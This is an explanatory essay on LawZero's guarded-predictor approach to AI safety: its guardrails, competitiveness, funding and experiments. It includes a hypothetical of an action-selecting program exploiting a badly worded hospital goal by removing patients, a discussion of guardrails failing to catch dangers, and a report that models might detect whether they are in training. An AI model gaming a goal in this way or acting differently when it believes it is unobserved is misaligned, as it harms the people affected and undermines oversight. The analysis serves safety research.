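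The cost depends on how capable the checker has to be. Wiblin estimated that a checker as capable as the system it watches would roughly double the computing bill. Bengio said that a guardrail could be smaller because predicting harm is a narrower job. That might hold for ordinary requests, but it is hard to reconcile with Bengio's own objection to small classifiers. An honest checker won't side with the agent, but it could still miss a danger that only the agent is capable enough to recognize.

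### How a predictor becomes an agent

A short program can turn the predictor into an agent. The program lists some possible actions, asks the predictor how likely each one is to achieve a goal $G$, and carries out the action with the highest probability:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a\, Q(G \mid c, \operatorname{do}(a)).$$

Suppose the hospital that wanted a shorter waiting list uses such a program. The predictor gives a 55% chance of success for hiring staff, 60% for opening at weekends, and 95% for removing every patient who fails to answer a letter within a week. All three estimates are correct, and the program starts removing patients. No one trained the predictor to shorten the list, but the program selects actions by their consequences, so it can exploit a badly worded goal just as a system trained on outcomes can.

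A guardrail would block the removals if its designers had named "patients go without treatment they need" as a harm, but it might not if they had named only deaths in the hospital.

Bengio and colleagues don't try to keep agency out of the whole system, but they require auditable criteria for these choices, as they do for the choice among self-fulfilling forecasts. This lets the hospital find the goal in a line of code and change it. In a network trained on outcomes, the goal is spread across billions of parameters and may not be the one the developers intended. But an auditor can't tell from the line "choose the action most likely to shorten the list" which action the program will choose. The auditor would also have to examine the proposals, and a capable system could produce them faster than people could read them.

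The theorem about dangerous predictors does not cover agents built this way. Bengio and colleagues prove their bound for a single predictor behind its guardrail, and leave agents and groups of interacting predictors to future work. The program in the hospital example searches for actions with high estimated success, so it will tend to find actions whose success the predictor overestimates. The theorem limits how often training produces a dangerous pattern of errors, but not what a search can do with the ordinary errors that remain.

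In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio said that he was working on an agent with the same kind of guarantee. One network would predict both which actions would reach the goal and which would cause harm. Its developers would control both the agent and the guardrail, so they could train the agent to avoid areas where the guardrail is uncertain. This would address the contest between the two more directly than adding a checker to someone else's system. This approach depends on the network estimating its own uncertainty well, which is hardest in situations unlike anything in its data. Bengio said that his guarantees don't formally require such an estimate, but the July 2026 paper does not extend its proof to the agent.

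### Honest answers for dishonest people

An honest predictor gives accurate answers even to people with bad aims. If a fraudster asks which of five letters is most likely to persuade a pensioner to send money, the accurate answer helps the fraudster. The guardrail could block the question, as Bengio expects it to block questions about building bombs. However, the guardrail is code outside the predictor, so anyone with a copy of the predictor could run it without the guardrail.

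Bengio and colleagues therefore exclude deliberate misuse from their safety claims. Bengio now thinks a small group using AI to set up a worldwide dictatorship is more likely than an accidental loss of control, partly because he sees a technical way to avoid losing control. A predictor that forecasts which opponents will organize a protest could be very useful to such a group even if it has no goal of its own.

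Bengio proposes a political remedy, a treaty whose members would build advanced AI safely, share its benefits and not use it to dominate one another. Wiblin objected that the member governments might together oppress everyone else, or that one might seize control. Bengio answered that the treaty should start with democracies, state its commitments clearly and eventually admit the rest of the world. LawZero has also appointed a board to help decide whom to work with and how to share its research. Goldman (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, reports that the board's members include the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Although a board can control what LawZero releases, it cannot control what others build from the methods LawZero publishes.

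### Can it compete with ordinary agents?

Companies might ignore a safer design if it is less useful. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argued that systems that only give information will lose to agents for two reasons. The more obvious is speed. An agent can act immediately, while a tool has to wait for a person to read its answer and decide, so a company that removes the person gains an advantage.

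Less obviously, acting also makes a system better at predicting. A system has to choose what to read, which calculations to run, when to stop thinking and which experiments to try. These choices are actions, and a system can learn to make them well by trial and error. On this view, a developer who forbids learning from outcomes makes the system somewhat less intelligent as well as less convenient.

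Consequence invariance allows rewards for matching a fixed answer key, so a predictor could still learn by trial and error which calculations to run and when to stop.

Some of the best-known evidence for reinforcement learning comes from training that the rule would mostly allow. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported training a model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning without first showing it worked examples of reasoning. For mathematics, the reward depended on whether the model's final answer matched a known one. Its score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

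It is less clear how much of this improvement was new ability. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) compared models before and after such training. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models solved more of the problems when both had many attempts. The training seemed mainly to make models more reliable at finding solutions they could already reach. Longer or different training might do more, but the result suggests that a good predictor could already have much of the ability that reinforcement learning brings out.

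Learning to act is a harder case for LawZero. Wiblin pointed out that language models from a year or two earlier knew a great deal but struggled to navigate a web page, and that developers had to train them much more to make them useful agents. The extra correct work in Shen's experiments is further evidence that such training helps.

Bengio replied that the predictor could learn from records of what other agents did and what happened next. This would let it estimate where each click on a web page leads, without being rewarded for clicking. It could also use records of events that no agent caused. But an agent working from such estimates will eventually reach situations that the recorded agents never met. An ordinary reinforcement learner can practise in those situations and correct its mistakes within the same run. LawZero's system would have to record the mistakes and learn from them in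 a later run, so it would probably improve more slowly.

Bengio expects the design to cost about as much to train as an ordinary model, because it can use the same network architectures, hardware and raw text. Only the objective and the way the data is processed differ. He also expects it to be more capable, because its intermediate statements have to support its conclusion, whereas a language model's written reasoning can be plausible nonsense that happens to pass the tests. An AI that learns causes as well as correlations should also cope better when circumstances change.

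Those hopes are reasonable, but they concern training more than use. Each guarded answer requires at least three estimates: the answer, the risk of releasing it and the risk of withholding it. If the system averages each estimate over 20 sets of intermediate statements, it needs at least 60 calculations, plus the search for a forecast that stays correct after people have read it. This much computation might be practical for approving a bank transfer, but not for approving every word in a conversation.

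Wiblin doubted that the approach would make models more capable, since companies would presumably be investing in it if it did. Bengio answered in April 2026 that he had not yet published the mathematics, and that companies were too busy competing with one another to consider a different approach. The paper came out in July, so the first explanation no longer applies.

### Where LawZero stands in late 2026

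LawZero has raised far more money than it had when Bengio gave that interview. It started in June 2025 with US$30 million, and a Gates Foundation grant for new benchmarks and algorithms helped bring the total above US$35 million, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*. On 16 September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to C$300 million. Yoon (2026), in *Canada is investing $150M to make AI safer. Will it work?*, puts Canada's share at C$150 million and Germany's at €100 million.

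*Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) reports that the money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and computing infrastructure in Canada. Two Canadian data-centre companies, Hypertec and 5C, are partners in the computing project. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that hundreds of millions of dollars would be enough for a proof of concept, but training a full-scale model from scratch would cost billions.

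The published research is still mostly theoretical. LawZero lists the non-technical overview, the 2025 paper on the dangers of agents and the experiment in which language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters detected disturbances to their internal activity. Developers use one of these disturbances, dropout, during training, so the researchers suggest that a model might be able to detect from its internal activity whether it is in training. Any plan to test a predictor would need to consider this possibility.

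Besides the product demonstrations planned for 2027, Bengio described in the interview two kinds of experiment that would come before a full-scale model. In one, researchers would train models with fewer than 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. In the other, they would fine-tune a larger existing model with the new objective and data, and measure whether it deceives people less as the fine-tuning continues. Fine-tuning is much cheaper, but the mathematical guarantee would not apply to the resulting model.

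Most of the open models the researchers tried for the second approach lost points on standard benchmarks after a little fine-tuning on any data, probably because the models' developers had trained them too closely on those tests. A lower score after LawZero's training would therefore not show that the new method had made the model less capable. Comparing the model with a copy fine-tuned for just as long on ordinary text would help separate the effect of the method from the effect of fine-tuning itself.
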